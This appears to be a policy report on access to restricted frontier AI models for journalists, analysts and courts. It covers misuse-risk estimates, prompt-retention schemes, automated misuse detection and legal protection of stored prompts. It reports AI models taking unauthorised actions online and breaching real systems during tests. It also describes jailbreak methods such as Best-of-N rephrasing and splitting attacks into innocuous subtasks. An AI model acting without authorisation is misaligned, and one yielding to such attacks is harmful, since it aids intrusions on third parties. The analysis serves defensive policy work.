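|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 incidents, each adding $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Hosted secure environment | Halves the chance of an incident | $6.3 million |
| Narrow tasks | The model allows 50% of harmful requests instead of 80% | $5 million |
| Query cap | Halves the damage an attacker can do with the seat | $2.5 million |
| Ten operators who run the model for everyone | 10 seats instead of 500, each ten times as exposed | $2.5 million |
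| Ten operators and narrow tasks | Both effects | $1 million |

In a hosted secure environment, the user works on a machine that somebody else runs and monitors. Theft is less useful if a stolen password works only from that machine and attack code can't be copied off it. But the host can make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems during tests. A specialist partner had built the tests, and Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Vetting would not have prevented these incidents, because no thief or dishonest user was involved.

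Some overseers also need the internet access that containment removes. For example, a laboratory may want to see which server a piece of spyware contacts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A laboratory could reduce this danger by running the spyware on a separate machine and giving the model only a recording of the traffic.

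An account could be limited to narrow tasks, such as explaining suspicious files that the user uploads. That could be enough for most spyware analysts but would be of little help to someone who wanted to break into a hospital's computer systems.

A query cap limits how much a thief can do before anyone notices. If a stolen seat allows 200 requests a day and the company shuts it after ten days, the thief gets at most 2,000 answers. The table probably overstates this benefit, because a clever thief would save those requests for steps that a downloadable model can't do. Caps also hinder legitimate document work, which takes many requests, more than the analysis of a single phone.

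With operators, a reporter gives files or questions to trained staff, who use the model and return the results. Ten operators could replace hundreds of seats, and a person would read each request before it reaches the model. Each operator would be a more attractive target, so the table assumes ten times the exposure. This arrangement is slower, and the operators learn what the reporter is working on. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for the few investigations that need a version with fewer refusals, but a newspaper would be foolish to accept them for everyday research.

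### Analysis, cyber and biology

For document analysis, planning and other general work, the extra risk is close to zero once the public can buy the same model, since a thief could buy a subscription instead. Before release, a stolen account might help with fraud or propaganda, but only for the weeks or months until everybody can get the model. Overseers who request early access to a general model should therefore not have to meet the security standards of a malware laboratory, provided the early version keeps its cyber and biology safeguards.

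Cyber abilities fit the worked example best, because the damage from separate attacks adds up and other tools already help attackers. Each incident could do a lot of damage. In June, a US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found flaws in classified systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). But about 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as Tom's Hardware reported. If they are right, an attacker without stolen access to the model could already do much of the same damage.

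Biology differs because a single incident could be catastrophic, though nearly all would cause no harm. Suppose one in 1,000 incidents led to an outbreak that cost $100 billion and would not otherwise have happened. Then 500 seats with 2.5 incidents a year would add $250 million of expected harm annually, 20 times as much as in the cyber example. If the rate were one in a million, they would add $250,000. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and a query cap gives little protection if a few answers are enough to cause harm. Few overseers need this ability, and a newspaper can put its questions to a university department that already has access, so any new seats are hard to justify.

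### As downloadable models catch up

Anyone can run a downloadable model without an account, a log or a company that can cut off access, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Hurel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a criminal tool from 2023 that its maker claimed to have built by training an open model on material about malware. As downloadable models improve, an attacker gains less from stealing a recipient's access to a restricted model.

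Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is counted from April 2026, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One benchmark doesn't show that Kimi K3 can write exploits as well as Mythos, and the gap may be wider in cybersecurity than in general work.

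The next table again covers the 500 seats with relaxed cyber safeguards and no containment. Its figures are based on the assumption that downloadable models catch up steadily over nine months.

| Months after release | Damage the attacker could do anyway | Extra damage per incident | Extra harm at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 million | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $4.7 million | $3.3 million | $8.3 million |
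| 6 | $6.3 million | $1.7 million | $4.2 million |
| 9 | $8 million | None | None |

About 56 per cent of the extra harm over the nine months falls in the first three, so a company that admitted overseers three months late would avoid that share. The delay would suit a laboratory that mostly sees familiar spyware. It would defeat the purpose for a court or newsroom that wants a new general model as soon as the government has it, but the added risk in that case is already small.

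The extra harm in the last column disappears because attackers everywhere now have the ability, so the world is more dangerous unless defenders have used the time well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, then fixed them. An attacker who later gets an equally good model can't use those flaws against anyone who has updated the browser.

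A programme that always provides the newest model never reaches the bottom row, because each release restores part of the gap. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. It could give spyware analysts the previous version, with fewer refusals, and reserve the newest for intrusions they can't explain using the older one. This would keep most of the benefit at much lower risk.

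## Monitoring logs and ways to keep prompts private

An AI company can shut down a stolen or misused seat only after it notices the misuse, and some misuse can be detected only by checking earlier prompts. A newsroom's earlier prompts may contain a source's name, whole pages of a leaked file or plans for a story about the AI company itself. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system that searches stored prompts for misuse without letting the company's staff read them. Anthropic's system reached public beta in November. OpenAI planned to start rolling out its system in September, but there is no public sign that it is in general use.

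### Misuse that shows only across many requests

When a model refuses a question, an attacker can resend it hundreds of times with small changes, such as random capitals or scrambled letters, until one version gets an answer. Researchers call this Best-of-N jailbreaking. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 versions have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). John Hughes and colleagues described the method in December 2024. Using up to 10,000 versions of each question, they got GPT-4o, then a leading model, to answer 89 per cent of the harmful questions in their test. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record can't detect that they all came from one person.

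Attackers can also divide a crime into parts that look innocent. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. They gave it small technical tasks without explaining the whole plan. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent passed attack tasks to others and kept stolen logins from one session to the next. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a simpler example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools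 can detect in a later one.

Stolen accounts are hard to spot for a similar reason. Each of a thief's requests may look ordinary and stand out only when compared with the owner's usual activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as one reason the company keeps prompts.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its exemptions

By early April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. A new data retention rule for models that Anthropic designates as especially capable and risky took effect on 9 June, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, but no Opus or Sonnet models. An organisation with zero data retention can therefore generally still use Opus 5.5 without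 Anthropic keeping its prompts.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days while automated systems scan them, then deletes them unless the systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material. Each time a reviewer does so, it is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention.

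The log should help Anthropic catch an employee who opens a newspaper's prompts out of curiosity. The newspaper benefits directly only if it can see who has opened its prompts, and Anthropic offers those records only to eligible organisations.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike the retention rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted "real risks to our business success" but called retention essential for stopping attacks that span many requests. Companies with sensitive data did object, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic announced a temporary exemption, which now lets eligible organisations use Fable with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic contacts the organisations it considers eligible, though others can ask. It may withdraw the exemption. Filters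 still check every request as it arrives.

Anthropic has been stricter with members of its Cyber Verification Program. In April, its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July, they could join if they set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Anthropic now requires retention for all members, except that organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme for internal work without retention.

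That exemption may not help a laboratory that examines an activist's phone, because Anthropic could treat the activist as an outside customer. In that case, any of her messages that the laboratory put in a prompt would stay in storage for at least 30 days.

Individuals on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans cannot get zero data retention. The June rule changed nothing for them because Anthropic already kept their chats. It can keep a chat for up to five years if the user allows training on it, and ordinarily keeps it for 30 days if not.

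### Detection without human readers

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the 30-day store of prompts and answers from Anthropic to the customer's cloud account, where the customer can encrypt them with its own keys and decide which employees may open them. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen logins.

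When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security staff. It contains no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec, so the staff have to look up the conversations in their own storage. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read those conversations. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a newsroom that wants all three has to turn on each one.

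The first customers received the system on 23 November 2026, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). It was still in beta that week and did not work on Microsoft's cloud service. In September, Anthropic had also promised support for Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations, but Pogorelec's list of where the beta works does not include it.

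OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers can keep the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. The company can then act against the account, but its staff cannot open the prompts. The customer receives the full alert and may share relevant prompts to support an appeal. A newspaper suspended by mistake might therefore have to choose between losing its account and showing OpenAI the material it wanted to keep private.

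US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for its staff to review, even for customers with zero data retention. A newsroom with a leak about child abuse would need legal advice before uploading any images.

The two designs differ most when the customer itself is dishonest. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, which works well if the culprit is a thief, a rogue employee or a malfunctioning agent. If the customer is a front organisation posing as a newsroom, the alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what, if anything, the company learns from a Safety Case. Anthropic would still have its filters on individual requests, and it keeps their results even under zero data retention, but they are weakest against the attacks that the new system is meant to find.

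OpenAI's design seems safer for a programme that impostors will try to enter, because the company learns of the pattern and can close the account. The design is also less private, because OpenAI can infer roughly what a newspaper is working on from an alert marked as cyber-related. That could matter if OpenAI is the subject of the story.

Customers have to take much of this on trust. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, called OpenAI's design feasible but thought it would be hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until the paper appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could check that the system finds patterns without anyone there reading the prompts. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear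 to have published it.

In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* linked to a white paper the company had published on its 30-day rule, but that was almost three months before it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Neither company appears to have released an independent audit of its newer system.

Remote attestation, in which a server gives cryptographic proof of the software it is running, could let customers check some of the promises. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, includes it in *Improving Safety with Privacy* among the tools that could provide stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. A customer would have to check the software again after every update.

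Newsrooms have a particular reason to want an audit. The companies promise that their staff will not read prompts, but customers also need to know what the automated systems search for. An AI company could add a search for its own name. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI does this, but a newspaper investigating either company has no way to check.

### A leak under six arrangements

Suppose a newspaper receives 100,000 leaked pages about a defence contractor and uses AI to search them. Every page the model reads becomes part of a prompt, so a full log of the prompts is effectively a copy of the leak, with the reporters' questions added. The table shows what would happen to that log. The Private Safety Processing rows describe OpenAI's August plans.

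| Arrangement | Material kept | Where | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's own Claude Free, Pro or Max account | Chats and uploaded pages | Anthropic | Ordinarily 30 days; up to five years if the reporter allows training | The reporter; Anthropic staff in limited cases |
| Fable under the 30-day rule | Prompts and answers | Anthropic, or the cloud provider for some services | 30 days; up to two years if flagged | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
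| Fable under the temporary exemption | Filter results; flagged prompts and answers | Anthropic | Up to two years for flagged content | Possibly Anthropic staff, for flagged content only |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | Prompts and answers | The newspaper's cloud account | 30 days | People the newspaper authorises |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Prompts and answers | The newspaper's own infrastructure | No period announced | People the newspaper authorises; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of alerts |
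| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | Encrypted prompts and answers | OpenAI | No period announced | People with the newspaper's keys; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of alerts |

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives the newspaper control of the log, but a hacker who broke into the newspaper's cloud account, or police who seized the account, would find up to a month of prompts. There would mostly be no log under the temporary exemption, so a newspaper that has the exemption should probably keep it for as long as Anthropic allows.

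The newspaper's software developers could also create a log by accident, because Anthropic does not apply zero data retention to every feature. Documents uploaded through its file-storage service stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. Batch processing, an obvious way to send 100,000 pages, keeps data for 29 days, and the containers in which Claude runs code can keep it for up to 30 days. Anthropic does not block these features for customers with zero data retention, so a developer could easily use one without realising what it stores. Sending each PDF in an ordinary request avoids the problem.

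Reporters who use the ordinary chat interfaces of Claude Team and Enterprise cannot get zero data retention. Organisations can also review their employees' use through Anthropic's Compliance API. Transcripts of Claude Code or Cowork sessions on an employee's own computer last six years unless the organisation sets a shorter period, which an editor who has heard only about the 30-day rule might not think to do. The API does not capture local sessions with zero data retention.

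### When reporting looks like an attack

Investigations of hacking and weapons can produce the same patterns as misuse. A reporter investigating how criminals got into a hospital's computers might ask about a flaw in its software one day, and a week later about remote access and the security tools that should have raised an alarm. Houze used almost the same sequence to illustrate a cyberattack. A reporter investigating a chemical attack might ask which ingredients the attackers needed, where they could have bought them and how the gas spread through a building. If the model refuses, an honest reporter will probably reword the question several times, which resembles the start of a Best-of-N attack. A foreign correspondent who logs in from three countries in a week may look like someone using a stolen password.

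As with identity checks, most of the people flagged may well be innocent. In an invented example, 10 of 100,000 users are attackers, and a system catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 honest users. It would flag about 100 honest people along with the nine attackers. People who investigate hacking and weapons are much more likely to be wrongly flagged than people who write marketing copy.

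Under the ordinary 30-day rule, a flag lets an Anthropic reviewer read the conversation and can extend its storage to two years. Anthropic is therefore most likely to read and keep conversations from the investigations most likely to involve frightened sources.

Human review can help an innocent reporter, because a person may recognise journalism that an automated system flagged as an attack. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the reviewer works for the newspaper and can ask the reporter about the story. OpenAI has to judge from a category and a severity rating unless the newspaper sends more information. OpenAI could reduce the harm from mistaken suspensions by recording that an account belongs to a newsroom and, except in an emergency, calling a named contact there before suspending it.

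### Freelancers and small organisations

Most freelancers do not qualify for the private options. Zero data retention is unavailable on Anthropic's consumer plans, and Axios reported that OpenAI's controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic grants zero data retention to organisations that request it from its sales staff and are approved. For Claude Code on its Enterprise plan, Anthropic restricts the option to "qualified accounts" and must enable it for each one. A freelancer could open a commercial API account with Anthropic and request it, but would have little bargaining power.

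The Cyber Verification Program offers retention exemptions only to organisations, so a freelance spyware analyst who joins has to let Anthropic keep their prompts.

A small NGO has a better chance than a freelancer because it can apply as an organisation, but completing the form on Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, does not guarantee access. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, whom it describes mostly by industry, such as finance, healthcare and law. Its announcement does not mention newsrooms or human-rights groups.

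Storage should be affordable. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfers. The text of 100,000 pages takes up about 300 megabytes, so even 50 complete readings would take up about 15 gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month to store at Amazon's usual prices. Scanned images would take more space. Staffing is a bigger problem, because the customer has to deal with the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Somebody must also manage the encryption keys, and a charity with four employees and no technician may do this less safely than Anthropic would.

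Small groups could share the work. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude pass the temporary exemption on to their own eligible business customers. If Anthropic agreed, a press-freedom organisation could build a document-search tool on those terms and offer it to local papers and NGOs, although these groups would have to trust the organisation with their files.

A freelancer with a dangerous leak does not have to wait for any of this. They can use a downloadable model to sort and search the documents on a computer with no internet connection. The model will be slower and somewhat less capable, but no AI company will receive the prompts.

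## Source confidentiality and legal privilege when prompts are stored

A prosecutor or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand a newspaper's prompts from the AI company that stores them, and the newspaper may not hear about it in time to object. Journalists have a duty, and sometimes a legal right, not to reveal their confidential sources. Legal privilege keeps certain communications between lawyers and clients out of evidence. These protections developed when reporters and lawyers kept their papers in their own offices, and they are weaker for records that someone else holds.

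### Demands to the company that holds the records

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs government demands for data from companies that store or process it for others. Prosecutors can get basic account details with a subpoena. They can get records of who contacted whom with a court order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant to an investigation. Getting the contents of messages generally takes a search warrant, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Courts have not clearly settled how the Act applies to chatbots, but a prompt would probably count as content. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's data about a ChatGPT user.

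A company may normally tell a customer about a demand for the customer's data (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2025). A judge can forbid this if, for example, telling the customer would probably endanger someone or lead someone to destroy evidence.

In the closest case so far, prosecutors investigating an article about a secret military operation asked LinkedIn for 18 months of records on a group of journalists. According to Yemi, in *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ's secret records grab*, the records would show whom the journalists had messaged but not what they wrote, and a judge barred LinkedIn from telling the journalists. LinkedIn challenged the order. The ACLU (2026) supported a challenge with a brief arguing that judges must consider the interests of the users, whose privacy is at stake.

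On 10 November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled unanimously that the order was too broad. It told the trial judge to narrow the order but refused to cancel it. The journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in that period, and the order would have exposed every confidential source they had contacted through LinkedIn, according to the Free Speech Center's *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (2026). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026) predicts that the ruling will become a leading decision.

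The same reasoning should help a newspaper whose prompts are stored on an AI company's servers, because prompts can reveal far more than a list of contacts. But the decision binds federal courts in only five states, and the journalists benefited from it only because LinkedIn was willing to fight in court. An AI company that wanted a government contract might be less willing.

### Press laws and records held by others

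Most state shield laws protect reporters more clearly than their records. New York's, for example, stops judges from punishing a professional journalist who refuses to name a confidential source. An AI company is not a journalist, and if it refused to hand over a reporter's stored prompts, it would be doing so on the reporter's behalf. In *New York Times v. Gonzales* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted that any right reporters have to withhold information also covers their records at a telephone company, but it decided that the prosecutors' need for those records outweighed the right.

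California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, normally requires anyone who subpoenas a journalist's records from a third party to give the journalist five days' notice. However, state shield laws do not bind federal prosecutors in federal criminal cases, and Congress has never passed a federal shield law. Federal judges can therefore still punish reporters for protecting a source. One judge fined Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News journalist, $800 a day, though Law360's *Supreme Court Stays Fine In Journalist's Appeal* reports that the Supreme Court has put the penalty on hold.

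The PRESS Act, the stalled federal shield bill, would fill much of this gap. It would cover companies that store or process information electronically for their customers, a description that fits AI companies well. A journalist would normally receive notice and a chance to be heard before a judge ordered disclosure.

The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 generally bars investigators from using a warrant to take notes, drafts or other documents from somebody who intends to publish. They have to use a subpoena instead, which gives the person time to object. The Act covers anyone who gathers material for publication, so a campaign group preparing a public report could qualify.

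Bitkower, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Media Organizations Face New Risks from DOJ*, identify a large exception to the Act for journalists suspected of a related crime. Merely possessing national-security information can be enough for the exception to apply. A journalist whose rights are violated can sue for at least $1,000, but the Act does not stop prosecutors from using what they found.

The Act protects material "possessed by" a person who intends to publish, and it is unclear whether a newspaper still possesses a prompt stored on an AI company's server. A lawsuit that Florida journalist Tim Burke filed in September 2026 may help settle this. Federal agents secretly searched his Google and Twitter accounts in 2023, and prosecutors did not mention the Act to the judge who approved the searches, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's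 accounts omitted press law*. But Burke also faces criminal charges, so a court might decide the case on the exception for suspects without ruling on possession.

The Justice Department's own rules barred most demands for journalists' records, including records held by service providers, until Attorney General Pam Bondi loosened them in April 2025. Prosecutors now weigh press freedom against national security, public safety and law enforcement. The rules still apply to outside companies that hold journalists' communications records or business records about newsgathering, and a log of prompts could arguably be either. But as Bitkower and colleagues explain, the department no longer counts receiving or publishing classified documents as newsgathering. It can also wait until 90 days after it receives the records to tell the journalist, and nobody can sue to enforce the rules.

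European law gives broader protection on paper. Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, fully in force since August 2025, bars EU states from forcing media organisations or their editorial staff to reveal sources. It also protects anyone who might know the sources through a regular or professional relationship with the organisation or its staff. An AI company that processes a newspaper's files arguably has such a relationship, so a European newspaper has a stronger case than an American one that its material stays protected on the company's servers. States can make exceptions that have a basis in law, are justified by an overriding public interest and are proportionate, but a judge or another independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. Article 4 does not bind American courts, so a Paris newspaper that uses an American company's servers may still have to rely on American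 law.

### Searches and subpoenas aimed at reporters

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, while investigating a government contractor accused of mishandling secrets. They took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and a watch. Most of the seized material had nothing to do with the contractor. Natanson had nearly 1,200 confidential sources in more than 120 federal agencies and offices.

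Magistrate Judge William Porter had rejected earlier versions of the warrant and limited the final one to records from or about the contractor. Prosecutors never mentioned the Privacy Protection Act, and Porter admitted he had not known about it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of 24 February for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, he withdrew the government's permission to examine the devices. The court would search them itself and return everything the warrant did not cover. The government had proposed that a "filter team" of its own staff separate the relevant files, but Porter thought the government's interest in finding leakers made it poorly suited to protect a reporter's sources.

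On 4 May, District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the arrangement over the government's objection in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. He reasoned that a filter team would in effect nullify the Act, because government employees would read the protected material to set it aside.

Natanson was at home when the agents arrived, so the *Post*'s lawyers could contact the government that day. A week later, they obtained an order that stopped the government from reviewing the devices. If the FBI had taken the same notes from an AI company under a secrecy order, nobody at the newspaper could have asked a judge to intervene. Natanson said her sources had gone silent even with the court's help.

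Prosecutors have also tried to make reporters testify. In March 2026 they subpoenaed three *Wall Street Journal* reporters. They dropped those subpoenas in June, along with one to a *Post* reporter, after the newspapers objected in court (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026). In July they sought testimony and phone records from *New York Times* journalists. *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that they withdrew those subpoenas after a judge questioned almost every part of the government's approach. Matthew Cole, a freelancer who had written for the *Times* about a failed military mission in North Korea, was still fighting a subpoena in November. In all these cases the journalists or their employers knew about the demand for testimony and could object.

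### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Opponents in private lawsuits can get logs too. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other newspapers and authors have brought similar claims. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* quotes the order, which applied even when a user had asked for deletion or privacy law might require it. The order did not affect OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu customers, or software developers with zero data retention. The duty to keep new logs ended on 9 October 2025, with some exceptions.

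On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search for chats that involved the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang thought other chats could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. She considered users' privacy adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

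In December 2025, Wang refused to reconsider her order that OpenAI disclose 20 million ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

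The 20 million chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and developer accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample could easily include chats from a reporter who used a personal account. OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. If it had 20 billion, the sample took one in every 1,000, and a reporter with 1,000 chats had about a 63 per cent chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Removing names may not protect a source if only three people saw the document that the reporter pasted into the chat. The newspapers' lawyers are unlikely to look for other reporters' sources, but the next company to demand such a sample may have a stronger reason to do so.

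### Lawyers, clients and AI chats

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, used Claude in 2025 to work out a possible defence after learning that he was under investigation. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that prosecutors could read them, and published his reasons a week later.

Rakoff (2026) held in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's chats with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also had no good reason to expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Finally, he had consulted Claude without instruction from his lawyers, and sending them the results later did not make the chats privileged. The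 lack of instruction also defeated his claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case.

The confidentiality argument is the most doubtful part of the decision. Lawyers routinely discuss cases over commercial email services that may also disclose data in some circumstances, and courts do not generally treat this as giving up privilege. The outcome would have been the same without this argument, because Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer.

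Other judges have protected AI chats as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also decided in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff without a lawyer to hand over material from ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the two rulings. They are partly compatible because a client can lose attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider, but usually loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it. The judges disagree more directly on whether someone can create work product without a lawyer's involvement.

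Lawyers have a stronger claim to keep their own prompts confidential. In August 2024, a federal judge in California held in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* that prompts lawyers had written to test ChatGPT before suing OpenAI reflected their thinking about the case. OpenAI could demand only the prompts that the lawyers had relied on in their complaint. But it may already have had the others in its logs. A civil-society group that plans to sue an AI company should prepare the case using another company's model or a model running on its own computers.

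These rulings all come from trial judges, so other courts may decide differently. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner had used it on his lawyers' instructions. A campaign group involved in a lawsuit should therefore have its lawyers instruct researchers in writing to use the model, through a business account whose terms promise confidentiality.

### A judge's draft on a party's servers

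A judge's prompts can reveal a decision before the court announces it. Court staff already use commercial AI for drafting. In October 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that people in their chambers had used ChatGPT or Perplexity to help draft orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

Suppose a judge in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI asked ChatGPT to find weaknesses in a draft ruling against the company. OpenAI would then have the draft on its servers without the *Times* knowing it existed. Even if nobody at OpenAI read it, the *Times* could ask for a different judge, because federal law requires judges to step aside when somebody might reasonably question their impartiality.

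A court could forbid its staff to use a model made by a party to the case. This rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't help if the AI company joins the case later or has an interest in a case between other parties. A ruling on whether OpenAI may train on newspaper articles, for example, would affect Anthropic and Google too. In such cases, the court needs to run a downloadable model on its own machines, since nearly every company that sells a strong model has a stake in the result. In an ordinary burglary or divorce case, a conflict of interest is unlikely, and a contract with zero data retention would probably be enough.

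American courts generally protect judges' private deliberations from disclosure, but that rule developed to stop litigants from questioning judges and their clerks, and it is largely untested against demands for an AI company's logs. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales tells them to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. A court that applies for a restricted model should insist on storage that the company cannot read, even if the court might be able to claim privilege later.

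### Possible protections

**Notice before disclosure.** An AI company could promise to tell a newsroom about any demand for its stored prompts in time for it to object, unless a court forbids this. Courts most often forbid it in leak investigations, where newsrooms need notice most. The D.C. Circuit has made secrecy orders somewhat harder to get. Paul, Weiss' *DC Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act* explains that a judge, not the government, must find that secrecy is justified, even when one order covers many subpoenas. But Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* warns that secrecy is much harder to challenge once a court has issued the order. A promise of notice therefore protects newsrooms better if the company also promises to contest broad demands itself, as LinkedIn did.

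**No voluntary sharing.** The company could agree to release prompts only when the law compels it to. This would weaken one of Rakoff's arguments against privilege, because the customer would have better grounds to expect confidentiality. The contract could make an exception for threats to life, since the company may need to warn the police about an imminent attack. The company would have to verify each emergency request carefully, because forged ones have fooled Apple and Meta.

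When an automated system flags a law firm's or newsroom's prompts, the AI company could send them to reviewers bound by contract to keep them secret. This would reduce gossip and leaks inside the company, but a contract can't stop a court from ordering a reviewer to testify. The reviewers also wouldn't easily count as the lawyer's agents for purposes of privilege, because their job is to look for misuse by the customer, not to help with legal advice.

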